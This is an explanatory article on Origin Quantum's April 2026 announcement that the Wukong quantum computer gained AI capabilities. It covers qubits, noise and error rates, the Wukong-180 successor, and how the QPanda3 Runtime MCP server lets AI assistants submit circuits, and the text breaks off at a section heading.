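# Origin Wukong and artificial intelligence: what China's quantum computer gained in April 2026

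## What was announced, and the ideas needed to understand it

Origin Wukong (本源悟空) is a quantum computer in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China. The local company Origin Quantum built it and opened it to users over the internet in January 2024. Quantum computers store information in physical systems that obey quantum mechanics, which lets them solve certain problems in fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Wukong's processor is a chip with 72 working qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The qubits are superconducting circuits, which work only near absolute zero.

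On 20 April 2026 the company announced that Wukong had initially gained artificial intelligence (AI) computing capabilities. At the same time, it launched a language model that answers questions about quantum computing and a service that lets AI assistants send jobs to the machine. A headline about a quantum computer "gaining AI" can mean either that AI software makes the quantum computer easier to use or that the quantum computer does some of the computing for AI.

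### The announcement

Origin Quantum published the news in a post on Monday 20 April. A weekly digest for the Chinese technology industry, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), relayed the key phrase, 初步形成搭载人工智能运算能力, which roughly means "initially formed the capability to carry AI computing". Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran a report on 21 April. Xinhua, the state news agency, turned that report into a short English story, *China's homegrown quantum computer gains AI capabilities* (2026), which China Daily ran on 22 April.

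The translations differ slightly. Xinhua's English version says the machine "has been initially equipped with" AI computing capabilities. Three weeks later, Global Times' *Chinese company launches 4th-generation superconducting quantum computer globally, marking new breakthrough* (2026) reported that Wukong gained "the capability to support AI computing". A machine can support AI computing merely by being reachable from AI software, whereas one equipped with it should do some of the computing. The Chinese verb, 搭载 ("to carry on board"), allows either reading.

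Put together, the digest and Xinhua's story contain these claims:

- Wukong has AI computing capabilities, with the qualifier "initially".
- For the first time, quantum computing power developed in China connects "systematically" with AI applications.
- Several quantum AI tools are now available. Two have names: Origin Brain, a "quantum knowledge large model" for researchers, teachers and developers, and QPanda3 Runtime MCP, which lets a user submit tasks to the machine in ordinary conversation.
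- The team is exploring algorithms that combine quantum computing with AI for electric power, finance and industry.

Xinhua summed up the whole as a step from "usable" to "user-friendly". That describes the tools well and the first claim badly.

Neither text includes an accuracy score for Origin Brain, a comparison of how long an AI task takes on the quantum chip and on an ordinary one, or any other benchmark, and neither refers to a scientific paper. The digest describes the tools as products built on the machine that went online in January 2024, with the same processor it had then. On this evidence, any gain Wukong made in April 2026 was in the software around it.

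The claim to be first also needs some care. On 9 May, less than three weeks later, Origin Quantum opened a successor with a larger chip, Origin Wukong-180, as Zhu (2026) reported in *Chinese company launches more powerful quantum computer*. The developer told Global Times that this latest breakthrough marked the first systematic integration of Chinese quantum computing power into AI applications, which is the same claim made for the earlier machine. Perhaps the company means its whole programme, or perhaps somebody reused the earlier wording. The claim also depends on the word "systematic", since engineers in Hefei had announced in April 2025 that they had used a quantum computer to fine-tune a language model, which is a link to AI of some kind.

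### Who was speaking

The digest credits the April news to Origin Quantum. Xinhua credits it to the Anhui Provincial Key Laboratory of Quantum Computing Chips and quotes the laboratory's director, Guo Guoping. The headline of Global Times' *China’s home-developed Origin Wukong quantum computer integrates AI computing capabilities* (2026) refers to "developers". Guo is also the chairman of Origin Quantum, so the laboratory's account should not be read as independent confirmation of the company's claim. Cheng and Zhu interviewed him as chairman for *Nation's quantum computing rising* (2026) six weeks before the April news, during the annual session of the national legislature, where he is a deputy.

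Origin Quantum founded the Anhui Quantum Computing Engineering Research Center with a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory for quantum information at the University of Science and Technology of China, also in Hefei, and the provincial government approved it in early 2022, according to China Daily's *Anhui approves first quantum computing engineering research center* (2022). The centre and the key laboratory often issue joint statements. The Standard's *Chinas 3rd generation superconductor quantum computer comes online* quotes a deputy director of each from their statement on Wukong's launch, and Zhang (2026), in *China’s homegrown ‘Origin Wukong’ superconducting quantum computer develops dual capabilities in computing*, drew on another in June 2026. Xinhua's April story does not mention the engineering centre, but the centre announced the fine-tuning experiment of 2025.

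The claims all come from the company and its academic partners, so the provincial laboratory, the engineering centre, the newspaper and the news agency count as a single source. It is normal for them to announce their own work, and the claims may be perfectly accurate.

Guo told Science and Technology Daily that quantum computing and AI complement each other and that their fusion offers "a new path to break through traditional computing power bottlenecks". In the March interview with Cheng and Zhu, the emphasis was on self-reliance, because key technologies "cannot be asked for, bought or borrowed". The stated aim is to combine quantum computing with general-purpose computing, supercomputing and the computing that AI uses in one Chinese system. Guo Guangcan, a co-founder of the company, has gone further, predicting that an era of "quantum-super-intelligence" could begin within five years,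 according to the China research institute MERICS. How quantum computers might help AI depends on some physics.

### Qubits, gates and the Bell circuit

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two, a superposition, which physicists write as

|φ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

The numbers α and β are amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Measurement also destroys the superposition, so after a result of 0, the qubit is in state 0. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so two of them can cancel. This cancelling is called interference, and most of the power of quantum computing comes from arranging it well.

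A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones. A gate is an operation that changes these amplitudes reversibly, and a quantum circuit is a list of gates. *量子人工智能*, a Chinese review of quantum AI (杨, 蔡 and colleagues, 2026), describes three stages in running a circuit: setting all the qubits to 0, applying the gates in order, and measuring the qubits.

The standard first example has two qubits and two gates. Physicists call it the Bell circuit.

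1. Both qubits start at 0. The state is |00⟩.
2. A Hadamard gate acts on the first qubit and puts it into an equal superposition. The state is now (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2.
3. A controlled-NOT gate acts on both. It flips the second qubit if the first is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. The state becomes (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.
4. Measurement gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time. It never gives 01 or 10.

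Each qubit measured alone gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, yet the two results always match. The qubits are entangled, which means that the state of the pair can't be described by giving each qubit its own state. If the qubits had separate states a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and c|0⟩ + d|1⟩, the pair would have amplitudes ac, ad, bc and bd for 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the Bell state, ad = 0, so either a or d must be zero. But then ac or bd would also be zero, and in the Bell state both are 1/√2.

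Two coins glued together would also always agree, so step 4 alone cannot distinguish a Bell pair from a pair that was secretly 00 or 11 all along. Applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit just before measuring reveals the difference. The pair that was already 00 or 11 would then give all four results equally often. The Bell pair still gives only 00 and 11, because the amplitudes for 01 and 10 each have a positive and a negative contribution that cancel.

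As this small case shows, a gate acts on all 2ⁿ amplitudes together, but a measurement returns only one string of zeros and ones. If the amplitudes are spread evenly, that string is no better than a random guess. A popular account of why quantum computers are fast therefore needs correcting. *从实验室到产业化，量子计算离我们还有多远* (2026), an explainer in the People's Daily, says that qubits can try many possibilities in parallel, and China Daily, reporting the 2025 fine-tuning, wrote similarly of testing many possible solutions at once. An algorithm also has to cancel the amplitudes of wrong answers and increase those of right ones before the measurement. People know how to do this for some problems, such as factoring large numbers, but not for most.

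### Shots, noise and simulators

Each run of a circuit, called a shot, gives one random result, so users run it many times. A thousand shots of the Bell circuit should give about 500 of each result, with a typical scatter of 16 either way. Halving the relative error takes four times as many shots. Estimating an average precisely therefore takes many shots, which matters for machine learning because training needs a great many averages.

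Real hardware adds errors of its own. Gates are slightly inaccurate, qubits soon lose their state to their surroundings, and the measurement sometimes misreads a 0 as a 1. A thousand shots of the Bell circuit might come out as 478 for 00, 465 for 11, and 57 for the two results that should never occur (the figures are invented, but the pattern is typical). Errors accumulate as circuits grow. The reporter 吴 (2026) wrote in *“本源悟空”破解量子随机存储器扩展难题* that a team used Wukong to build quantum routers, parts of a future quantum memory that send data to an address. A single router had an average fidelity, or closeness to the ideal result, of 94.8%, while a network two layers deep had 82.4%.

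The long-term remedy is error correction, which combines many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. The 人民日报 explainer describes three stages of development: beating ordinary computers at some task, doing useful scientific work with logical qubits, and building a general machine that corrects its own errors throughout. It places worldwide progress between the second and third stages, and no general machine of this kind exists yet.

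Much "quantum" work also happens without a quantum computer. A simulator is an ordinary program that calculates what a circuit would output. For the Bell circuit, it tracks four amplitudes, which a phone could do. The number of amplitudes doubles with each extra qubit, so 30 qubits need about a billion and 72 need about 4.7 × 10²¹, far too many to store. Other methods avoid storing them all when the circuit is short or its qubits are only weakly entangled, so some circuits with many qubits can still be simulated.

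Some quantum circuits are probably too hard for classical computers to simulate. In late 2026, according to the same explainer, a team from the US company BlueQubit drew a million samples from an IBM processor in 19 seconds and estimated that the fastest supercomputer would need around 110 years to do the same. The task was random circuit sampling, which is used as a benchmark. When an AI experiment on a quantum computer uses small circuits, a simulator could usually have done the same thing.

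### Hybrid algorithms

Since present machines can run only fairly short circuits before noise takes over, most attempts to use them for AI are hybrid: an ordinary computer does most of the work and calls a quantum circuit for one step. A slight change turns the Bell circuit into an example. Replace the Hadamard gate with a rotation by an adjustable angle θ. The circuit now produces the state

cos(θ/2)|00⟩ + sin(θ/2)|11⟩,

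and the probability of measuring 11 is sin²(θ/2). Suppose the goal is to make that probability 80%. An ordinary computer starts with θ = 90°, asks for a thousand shots, and sees 11 about half the time. It tries 110° and sees about 67%. That is better, so it goes on in the same direction and settles near 127°.

This is a parameterised quantum circuit, and the loop trains it. Larger ones have dozens or hundreds of angles and take in data, for instance by setting some of the angles from the numbers in a data record. They are called "quantum neural networks" because the angles resemble the weights of an ordinary neural network. The ordinary computer still chooses each new angle, tracks the score and stops when the result is good enough. The quantum chip only supplies estimates, each of which requires a batch of shots and contains some noise.

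### What a large language model is

A large language model is a neural network trained on text. It performs a long series of multiplications and additions governed by adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, called weights or parameters. It takes in text cut into short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, which is how a chat assistant produces an answer. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over an enormous body of writing, so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. Developers often then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as answering questions about quantum physics. Fluent text can still be false, so a specialist model needs testing on its specialism. Many assistants can also use tools. The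 model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting assistants to tools this way. Language models run on ordinary chips, and none of this requires a quantum computer.

### Two directions

杨 and colleagues divide their field into two parts, which they label in English as "AI for Quantum" and "Quantum for AI". In the first, AI helps people build or use quantum computers. One group they cite tuned a semiconductor qubit fully automatically in three days, a job that takes experts weeks. Google's AlphaQubit, a neural network, identified which errors had occurred in a quantum computer more accurately than earlier methods. Another team used language models to store a laboratory's know-how and had them prepare entangled states on a superconducting processor without human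 help.

In the second direction, the quantum computer assists AI by taking over some step in training or running a model. The review traces this approach from early algorithms for linear algebra to today's parameterised circuits. It lists both the hopes and the obstacles, one of which is that large circuits can become very hard to train.

One way to tell which direction a claim belongs to is to imagine the quantum chip switched off. Origin Brain, which its makers describe as a source of knowledge about quantum computing, could still answer questions, so it belongs to the first direction. QPanda3 Runtime MCP would have no machine to send tasks to, but the AI assistant using it would be just as capable as before. According to Origin Quantum's *QPanda3 Runtime MCP Server*, the description that accompanies the code, an assistant can use the service to list the available quantum processors, run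 circuits, fetch results and cancel jobs. This also belongs to the first direction, because the AI is helping someone use a quantum computer, though that is very different from the calibration and error-correction work in the review. If a researcher used the service to run a circuit as part of an AI experiment, the experiment would belong to the second direction, and the service would only provide access to the quantum computer.

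The "first systematic link" to AI applications belongs with the tools, since they are the only link the announcement describes. The 2025 fine-tuning belongs in the other category. According to the engineering centre, a quantum computer helped adjust an AI model with a billion parameters, and part of the method relied on the chip. How large that part was, and whether an ordinary program could have done the same job, are questions about that experiment, which was not part of the April 2026 news.

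The headline claim of "AI computing capabilities", in its natural sense, belongs to the second direction, as does most of Guo Guoping's talk of breaking through bottlenecks, but both of the named products belong to the first. The planned hybrid algorithms for power, finance and industry would be a real case of quantum computing used for AI if they are developed, but in April the team was still "exploring" them. 科技日报, which had carried the announcement, reviewed the whole field two months later in *量子计算* (2026). The article reported more qubits, longer qubit lifetimes and fidelities above 99%, under a headline that ended 应用仍待探索 ("applications still to be explored").

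## The quantum computer and its error rates

A quantum chip's errors limit how many gates an AI experiment can run on it. These errors arise in the chip and in the equipment that cools, controls and reads it. Zhu reported that Origin Quantum divides its machines into four systems: the chip, the measurement and control electronics, the "environment support" (mainly a refrigerator) and the operating system.

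### The chip and its refrigerator

Wukong's qubits are transmons, superconducting circuits in which current oscillates. The two lowest energy levels serve as 0 and 1. Because the gaps between levels are unequal, a microwave pulse tuned to the gap between these two moves the circuit between 0 and 1 and rarely excites it to higher levels.

*Remote entanglement generation via enhanced quantum state transfer* (2025) describes the chip as a 6 by 12 grid of 72 qubits with 126 couplers. A grid of that size has 126 neighbouring pairs, so each pair has its own coupler. The couplers are also transmons but hold no data, which is why the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in its notice of the January 2024 launch, counted 198 qubits on the chip and 72 working ones.

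Every qubit has three connections. An XY line carries the microwave pulses that perform one-qubit gates, a Z line shifts the qubit's frequency, and a small resonator is used to read the result. A coupler has only a Z line, which turns the interaction between its two neighbours up or down. *Data-driven Quantum Dynamical Embedding Method for Long-term Prediction on Near-term Quantum Computers* (2023) gives the strength of this interaction as 0 to 80 megahertz, with two-qubit gates at 50. The qubits' frequencies alternate across the grid between about 5 and 4.5 gigahertz, which helps stop neighbours from exchanging energy by accident.

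Some of Origin Wukong's 72 qubits don't work. *Demonstrating a universal logical gate set in error-detecting surface codes* (2024) reported that only 62 were available. The chip map in *Demonstrating Coherent Quantum Routers for Bucket-Brigade Quantum Random Access Memory* (2025) still marked malfunctioning qubits and couplers.

The chip has to be extremely cold because a 4.5-gigahertz qubit needs very little energy to jump from 0 to 1. At one degree above absolute zero, heat alone would put the qubit in state 1 about 45% of the time. At a hundredth of a degree, the theoretical probability is below one in a billion. Dilution refrigerators, which cool by mixing two kinds of helium, can reach that temperature. According to Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication, Origin's newest machine also has electromagnetic shielding around the chip.

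### What happens while one circuit runs

When a user submits the Bell circuit from the previous section, the operating system queues the job, assigns it two neighbouring qubits and compiles it, which means rewriting the circuit in gates that the hardware can perform. The system's English name is Origin Pilot, but it also appears as Origin Sinan. *Origin Pilot* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes modules for scheduling, resource management, compiling and automatic calibration.

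The hardware's two-qubit gate is the controlled-Z, or CZ, which reverses the sign of the amplitude for 11 and leaves the other three amplitudes unchanged. The hardware has no controlled-NOT gate of its own, but a CZ with a Hadamard gate before and after it on the second qubit does the same thing, so the compiled Bell circuit contains three Hadamards and one CZ.

The control electronics, called Origin Tianji, turn this list into electrical pulses. A one-qubit gate takes 30 nanoseconds. For the CZ, the electronics adjust frequencies through the Z lines and switch on the coupler between the two qubits for 40 nanoseconds. The first two Hadamards can run at the same time, so the whole circuit takes about 100 nanoseconds.

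The next step is to read out each qubit using its resonator, whose frequency shifts slightly depending on whether the qubit is in state 0 or 1. The electronics send in a microwave signal and determine the state from the signal that returns. For one qubit in the 2024 surface-code experiment, they identified a 0 correctly 93.86% of the time and a 1 only 88.72% of the time. State 1 is harder to read because the qubit can drop to 0 during the measurement.

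The machine then repeats the circuit for the next shot. After the last shot, the cloud service can statistically correct for misread qubits before it returns the counts to the user.

### Calibration, and where AI comes in

The pulses only work if their frequency, strength and duration suit the particular qubit. The right values drift, and finding them is called calibration. Kong Weicheng, who led the development of the current control system, Tianji 4.0, told China News Service (2025) that tuning by hand takes more than a day per qubit. At that rate, tuning 72 qubits one after another would take over ten weeks.

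Origin Quantum released Tianji 4.0 in May 2025 and specified it for chips of more than 500 qubits. It has four programs. Three manage the servers, operate the qubits at a low level and connect to the operating system. The fourth, Visage, partly automates the tuning. It uses image recognition and deep learning, according to MERICS's *China leverages AI to make quantum computers more usable*. Image recognition makes sense here because many calibration measurements produce plots in which an engineer looks for a peak or a curve. Kong said that ordinary engineers could now do work that used to require a doctorate.

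Kong gave no figure for how much time Visage saves. MERICS mentions a prediction that the new system would shorten development by 30%, but that covers a whole product cycle. Coherent Tech, a competitor in Beijing, says calibrating a 72-qubit chip takes more than 3,000 experiments and involves about 1,000 parameters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Quantum-AI Sector Grows to 23 Firms* (2026). This took the company about two weeks by hand and under 72 hours with AI. These are the company's own numbers, for its own equipment, but they give an idea of how much time AI calibration might save.

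It is unclear whether Wukong itself benefited. When Tianji 4.0 came out, the machine ran on the previous version, according to TMTPost's *China Unveils New Measurement, Control System in Boost for Quantum Computer Production* (2025). MERICS expected the company to build Tianji 4.0 into Wukong. If it did, AI was already helping to maintain the machine well before the April 2026 announcement.

The operating system is also meant to calibrate the computer automatically and run several users' tasks in parallel. CGTN (2026) reported in February 2026 that anyone could now download it. Marin Ivezic, whose consulting firm also works in quantum computer integration, examined the system's documentation in PostQuantum's *China's Quantum OS Play*. The download includes programming tools and simulators that a student can use on a laptop, but the scheduling and calibration functions work only with a quantum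 computer connected. Ivezic found no independent benchmarks of the system and could not establish whether the source code was open.

### 72 qubits or 102

News reports have described Wukong as a 72-qubit computer from its launch to the April 2026 story, including the version that the World Internet Conference (2026) carried. But *Variational quantum simulation of many-body dissipative dynamics on a superconducting quantum processor* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists 102 qubits for "Wukong".

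A different way of counting doesn't explain the discrepancy, since adding the couplers gives 198 and leaving out the faulty qubits gave 62 in 2024. A mistake is also unlikely. Guo Guoping and two co-authors list Origin Quantum as an affiliation on the paper, and a post on the company's cloud site, Origin Quantum's *Origin Wukong* (2025), had mentioned a 102-qubit "Wukong Chip" two months earlier. However, the post carries a disclaimer that it is not an official position, and a banner on the same page still advertises 72 qubits. The company most likely ran a second, larger chip under the same name, but this is a guess. In May 2026, it still told Global Times that this generation had 72 qubits.

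The two sets of performance figures are therefore best kept apart. For the 72-qubit chip, the 2023 paper on quantum dynamical embedding gives an average fidelity of 99.6% for one-qubit gates and about 97% for two-qubit gates. Liu and colleagues' averages for the 102-qubit version, dated October 2025, are:

- 99.74% for one-qubit gates
- 96.57% for two-qubit gates
- 33.44 microseconds for T1, the typical time before a qubit drops from 1 to 0
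- 6.93 microseconds for T2, the typical time for which a qubit keeps the phase relation between its amplitudes, on which interference depends

The two-qubit gates are the weak point in both cases, with about one error in every 30 uses. The causes include decoherence, which is the loss of energy and phase, and leakage, in which an imperfect pulse pushes a qubit into an energy level above the 1 state. If a CZ on the larger chip also takes 40 nanoseconds, it lasts only about 0.6% of T2, so decoherence probably causes a small share of the 3.43% error and imprecise control causes most of it. Better calibration could reduce the control error.

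### How errors add up

If errors are independent and the fidelity F is the chance that one gate works, which is a slight simplification, then the chance that n gates all work is Fⁿ. At a fidelity of 96.57%, a circuit with 20 two-qubit gates has about a 50% chance of running without a gate error, and a circuit with 100 has about a 3% chance. At 99.90%, those chances would be about 98% and 90%.

One-qubit gates matter much less. A hundred of them at 99.74% still leave a 77% chance of no error.

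A run with an error still returns a string of zeros and ones, so the user can't tell which runs to discard. Averaging over more runs helps only up to a point. If errors scramble the result completely and only 3% of runs are good, the signal shrinks to 3% of its proper size. Measuring it with the same relative precision then takes about a thousand times as many runs, because the number of runs grows with the square of the precision needed. For the circuit with 20 gates, the factor is only four.

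Liu and colleagues simulated a row of six interacting magnetic spins with a parameterised circuit of five layers. Each layer needs five CZ gates to link neighbouring qubits, so the circuit needs 25. At the average fidelity, a run would avoid gate errors about 42% of the time. A second experiment, with ten qubits, needed 45 CZ gates, which lowers the figure to 21%. The team improved its odds by choosing qubits with high fidelities. It also trained the circuits on a simulator beforehand and used the quantum computer only for the final measurements.

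The plotted results agree very well with theory, but for each point in the six-spin experiment the team ran the circuit 50 times, with 20,000 shots each time, and showed the run closest to the right answer. A user who didn't already know the answer could not have picked that run. The more useful finding comes from the mean and spread of all the runs, from which Liu and colleagues concluded that the results were reliable at the present noise level.

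### Wukong-180

Wukong-180, the May 2026 successor to Origin Wukong, has 180 working qubits and 251 couplers on a single chip. That is 1.39 couplers per qubit, down from 1.75 on the 72-qubit chip, though Quantum Computing Report still describes the ratio as high. If each coupler joins two qubits, a qubit now has 2.8 neighbours on average, compared with 3.5 before. Having fewer connections reduces unwanted interactions, but circuits need extra gates to link qubits that are far apart.

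Published figures differ for the computer's two-qubit gate fidelity, its most important number. Quantum Computing Report gives 99.90% for one-qubit gates, two-qubit gates and readout. *自主超导量子计算机“本源悟空-180”上线* (Ding and Chang, 2026), a Guangming Daily report based on information from the Anhui key laboratory, gives 99.9% for one-qubit gates but only 99% for two-qubit gates. Origin Quantum's home page, *Quantum Computing for Real-World Workloads*, advertises advances in gate fidelity without giving a figure.

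The error rates differ by a factor of ten. At 99% fidelity, a circuit with 20 two-qubit gates has an 82% chance of running without a gate error, and one with 100 has a 37% chance.

The lower figure is much more plausible. Quantum Computing Report also lists a T1 of 40 microseconds and a T2 of 20 microseconds. The T2 was measured by the echo method, which gives longer times because it cancels slow drifts. With that T1, a qubit in state 1 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of decaying during a 40-nanosecond gate. If two qubits each spend about half their time in state 1, decay alone would cause nearly all of the 0.1% error that the 99.90% figure allows, leaving almost no room for lost phase, leakage or imprecise pulses. The new chip's gates may be faster, but 99.90% would still need almost perfect control. Perhaps somebody copied the one-qubit figure into the wrong place.

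Even at 99% fidelity, the two-qubit error rate is less than a third of what Liu and colleagues reported for the 102-qubit version. A hundred-gate circuit, which would almost always have failed at the earlier rate, becomes usable.

### What outside users found in November 2026

The launch figures are averages that the maker measured. *Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check. The team, led from Guangxi University, used Wukong-180 through its cloud service between 16 and 20 November 2026 to test how noise limits a quantum memory. The experiment needed dependable qubits, so the team checked the quality of the ones it was using.

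The cloud service supplies calibration data for every qubit. The team used these data to select twelve promising chains of four qubits, but seven contained a faulty or badly miscalibrated qubit. If the faults fell at random and the chains didn't overlap, roughly one in five of the qubits that looked good in the data was bad. Twelve chains are a small sample, so the true share could be considerably lower or higher. The supplied data did not change during the five days, which may partly explain the bad selections, since qubits drift. The team eventually measured every candidate pair directly.

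The readout correction caused a subtler problem. Suppose a qubit misreads 5% of the time in both directions. If it is in state 0, about 5 shots in 100 should come out as 1, and the correction subtracts them. But by chance a batch may contain only 3, and subtracting 5 leaves a negative number. Such "quasi-probabilities" can't be actual probabilities, but they are necessary because over many batches they balance the values that came out too high. Origin's built-in correction rounds the values and deletes the negative ones, so this balance is lost.

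The correction did little harm for single qubit pairs, but it inflated a joint signal from nine pairs by 39% compared with what the individual pairs implied. The excess disappeared when the team used the raw counts instead. Such an error can mislead anyone looking for quantum effects, because it can resemble an extra correlation among many qubits.

Chen and colleagues ran into other limits as well:

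- The service's circuit optimiser cancelled gates that it should have kept, so some circuits no longer did what the team had written. They turned it off.
- The service refused circuits that measure a qubit partway through, which most schemes for error correction rely on.
- On one chain, the chance of misreading a 0 ranged from 0.7% to 8.8% over two days. In a later session, one of its qubits misread a 0 as a 1 in 47% of cases, hardly better than tossing a coin.

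These readout errors are hard to reconcile with a typical readout fidelity of 99.90%. So are the results from the nine qubit pairs that the team chose for the main experiment. Each circuit created a Bell pair, undid it and read both qubits. With no noise added on purpose, the average quality that the team measured implies a wrong answer about 7% of the time. If all gates and readouts worked 99.90% of the time, that rate should have been below 1%.

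Crosstalk was small, however. When 18 carefully chosen qubits ran at once, the nine pairs behaved independently to within about 2%, and the pairs' quality barely changed overnight. A skilled team could get reliable physics results from Wukong-180, but only by distrusting the automatic selection, correction and optimisation meant to make it easy to use. A beginner who submits a task through an AI assistant and accepts the default settings would have no reason to suspect a problem with these automatic steps.

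### Comparison with other superconducting machines

Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. Google Quantum AI's *Willow Spec Sheet* (2024) gives mean errors of 0.035% for one-qubit gates, 0.33% for two-qubit gates and 0.77% for readout, all measured while many qubits were operating simultaneously. Those figures were 17 months old when Wukong-180 went online, so they probably understate Google's current lead.

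China also has other chips with better gates. *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (2025) describes a chip with 121 qubits and 220 couplers. On the nine to twelve qubits in use, the median two-qubit error was 0.246% and T1 was around 140 microseconds, though a small selected region is easier to tune than a whole chip. In November 2026, Coherent Tech reported one-qubit fidelities above 99.9% for a newer machine, the same level as Wukong-180.

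The last column of the table applies the Fⁿ rule to these figures. The sources define and average errors slightly differently, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Chip | Source | Qubits | Two-qubit fidelity | T1 (microseconds) | 100 two-qubit gates without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong, 102-qubit version | Liu and colleagues | 102 | 96.57% | 33 | 3% |
| Wukong-180, lower figure | Ding and Chang | 180 | 99% | not given | 37% |
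| Wukong-180, higher figure | Quantum Computing Report | 180 | 99.90% | 40 | 90% |
| Willow | Google Quantum AI | 105 | 99.67% | 68 | 72% |
| 121-qubit chip, selected qubits | *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* | 121 | 99.75% | 134–141 | 78% |

If the higher figure for Wukong-180 were right, its two-qubit gates would have less than a third of Willow's error rate, and the company would surely have made that its headline.

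Low error rates let the leading groups run circuits that ordinary computers cannot simulate. In *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025), Google's team used 65 qubits of a 103-qubit processor to make measurements that no classical algorithm known at the time could reproduce. The University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, built Zuchongzhi-3, which has 105 qubits and 182 couplers. According to *Zuchongzhi-3 Sets New Benchmark with 105-Qubit Superconducting Quantum Processor* (Liu, Ge and Wu, 2025), it performs random circuit sampling 10¹⁵ times as fast as the fastest supercomputer.

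Wukong-180 has more qubits than any of these chips. Ding and Chang write that more usable qubits mean more computing power, but that holds only if the gates are accurate enough for the larger number of qubits. One round of two-qubit gates across all 180 qubits would use 90 gates, and at 99% fidelity per gate, the round would finish without an error about 40% of the time.

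## How an AI assistant sends a task to the quantum computer

QPanda3 Runtime MCP is a small program that runs on the user's own computer. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to pass requests from an AI assistant to Origin Quantum's cloud service and return the results.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once wrote a separate connection for each pairing of an assistant and a service. The US company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so that each service would need only one connection, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's programming kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

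The AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is the "host". A "server" is a program that gives the host access to a resource such as a database or a quantum computer. Despite its name, a server can run on a laptop. For each server, the host creates a "client", a connector that exchanges messages only with that server.

Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that the language model can call, resources are data for it to read, and prompts are ready-made templates for the user. The Model Context Protocol documentation sets out how a tool call works:

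1. The client requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the arguments.
2. The host makes the list available to the language model.
3. When the model writes a tool call, which consists of a name and arguments, the host intercepts it and the client sends it to the right server.
4. The server runs the function, and the host adds the result to the conversation for the model to read.

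The model uses the tool descriptions to choose a tool and fill in its arguments, so an error in a description can cause an error in the assistant's answer.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that the host keeps the full conversation and handles the user's consent. Origin Quantum therefore receives the circuit and its settings but not the discussion that led to them. The company that runs the language model usually receives all of these, as well as the results.

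### Nineteen tools and no language model

Origin Quantum published the server's code under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence. The package has four Python files: one starts the server, one defines it, one communicates with the cloud, and one holds helper functions. A script sets the package up for Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor and several other applications. The user also needs an API key, a long password that identifies an account on Origin's cloud.

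| Group | Tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3 | Sign in with a key; show saved and active accounts |
| Devices | 2 | List the available chips; show one chip's size, connections and gates |
| Running circuits | 4 | Sample or estimate, for one circuit or a batch |
| Pairing circuits with observables | 6 | Create, fill, run, list and delete sets of pairs |
| Tasks | 4 | Check status, fetch results, cancel, list recent tasks |

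The server also offers five resources but no prompts. One resource gives the status of the service, and the other four are ready-made circuits: the Bell circuit, a three-qubit version of it, a random number generator and a single qubit in superposition.

The server doesn't contain a language model, and its tools don't require one. Origin Quantum's examples call the tools from a few lines of Python. When a user talks to an assistant, the language model is whichever one the host application uses, and the quantum chip doesn't help run it.

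### Writing the circuit

Suppose a user asks an assistant to make a Bell state on Origin's quantum computer and measure it a thousand times. The language model first has to write the circuit in a form that the server accepts. It can use OriginIR, Origin Quantum's text format, which has one instruction per line. The Bell circuit takes six lines:

| OriginIR | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `QINIT 2` | Reserve two qubits, q[0] and q[1] |
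| `CREG 2` | Reserve two ordinary bits, c[0] and c[1], for the results |
| `H q[0]` | Apply a Hadamard gate to the first qubit |
| `CNOT q[0],q[1]` | Flip the second qubit if the first is 1 |
| `MEASURE q[0],c[0]` | Measure the first qubit and store the result |
| `MEASURE q[1],c[1]` | Do the same for the second |

The model needs no prior knowledge of any of this, because the description of Origin Quantum's sampling tool contains this exact circuit and one of the resources returns it ready to run. A successful Bell state therefore shows that the connection works, but not that the assistant can design a circuit. Measuring that ability requires tests of language models.

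OriginIR has gates with adjustable angles, a command that reverses a block of gates and another that makes a block depend on additional qubits. The language also has conditional branches and loops. In its programming guides, published under the name OriginQ, the company warns that QPanda3 doesn't support either, although the older QPanda2 did. A model trained on old examples could easily write a program that QPanda3 rejects.

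QPanda3 is the company's toolkit for building, compiling and simulating quantum programs. Zou, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *QPanda3*, argue that compiling a circuit and sending it to the machine often take longer than running it. They criticise text formats, including OriginIR, as wordy and slow to process, and offer a binary format called OriginBIS. In the company's tests of its own product, encoding a program in OriginBIS was 18.7 times as fast as in OriginIR, and decoding was 18.9 times as fast. In the same tests, QPanda3 compiled circuits for a square grid of qubits 15.87 times as fast on average as Qiskit, IBM's widely used toolkit.

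Such savings matter when an ordinary program calls the quantum chip thousands of times, as in training a parameterised circuit, but much less when an assistant makes the calls, since a language model may need several seconds to write each one. OriginIR's wordiness is an advantage for assistants, because a language model can write the code and a person can check it.

### Sending the task and reading the counts

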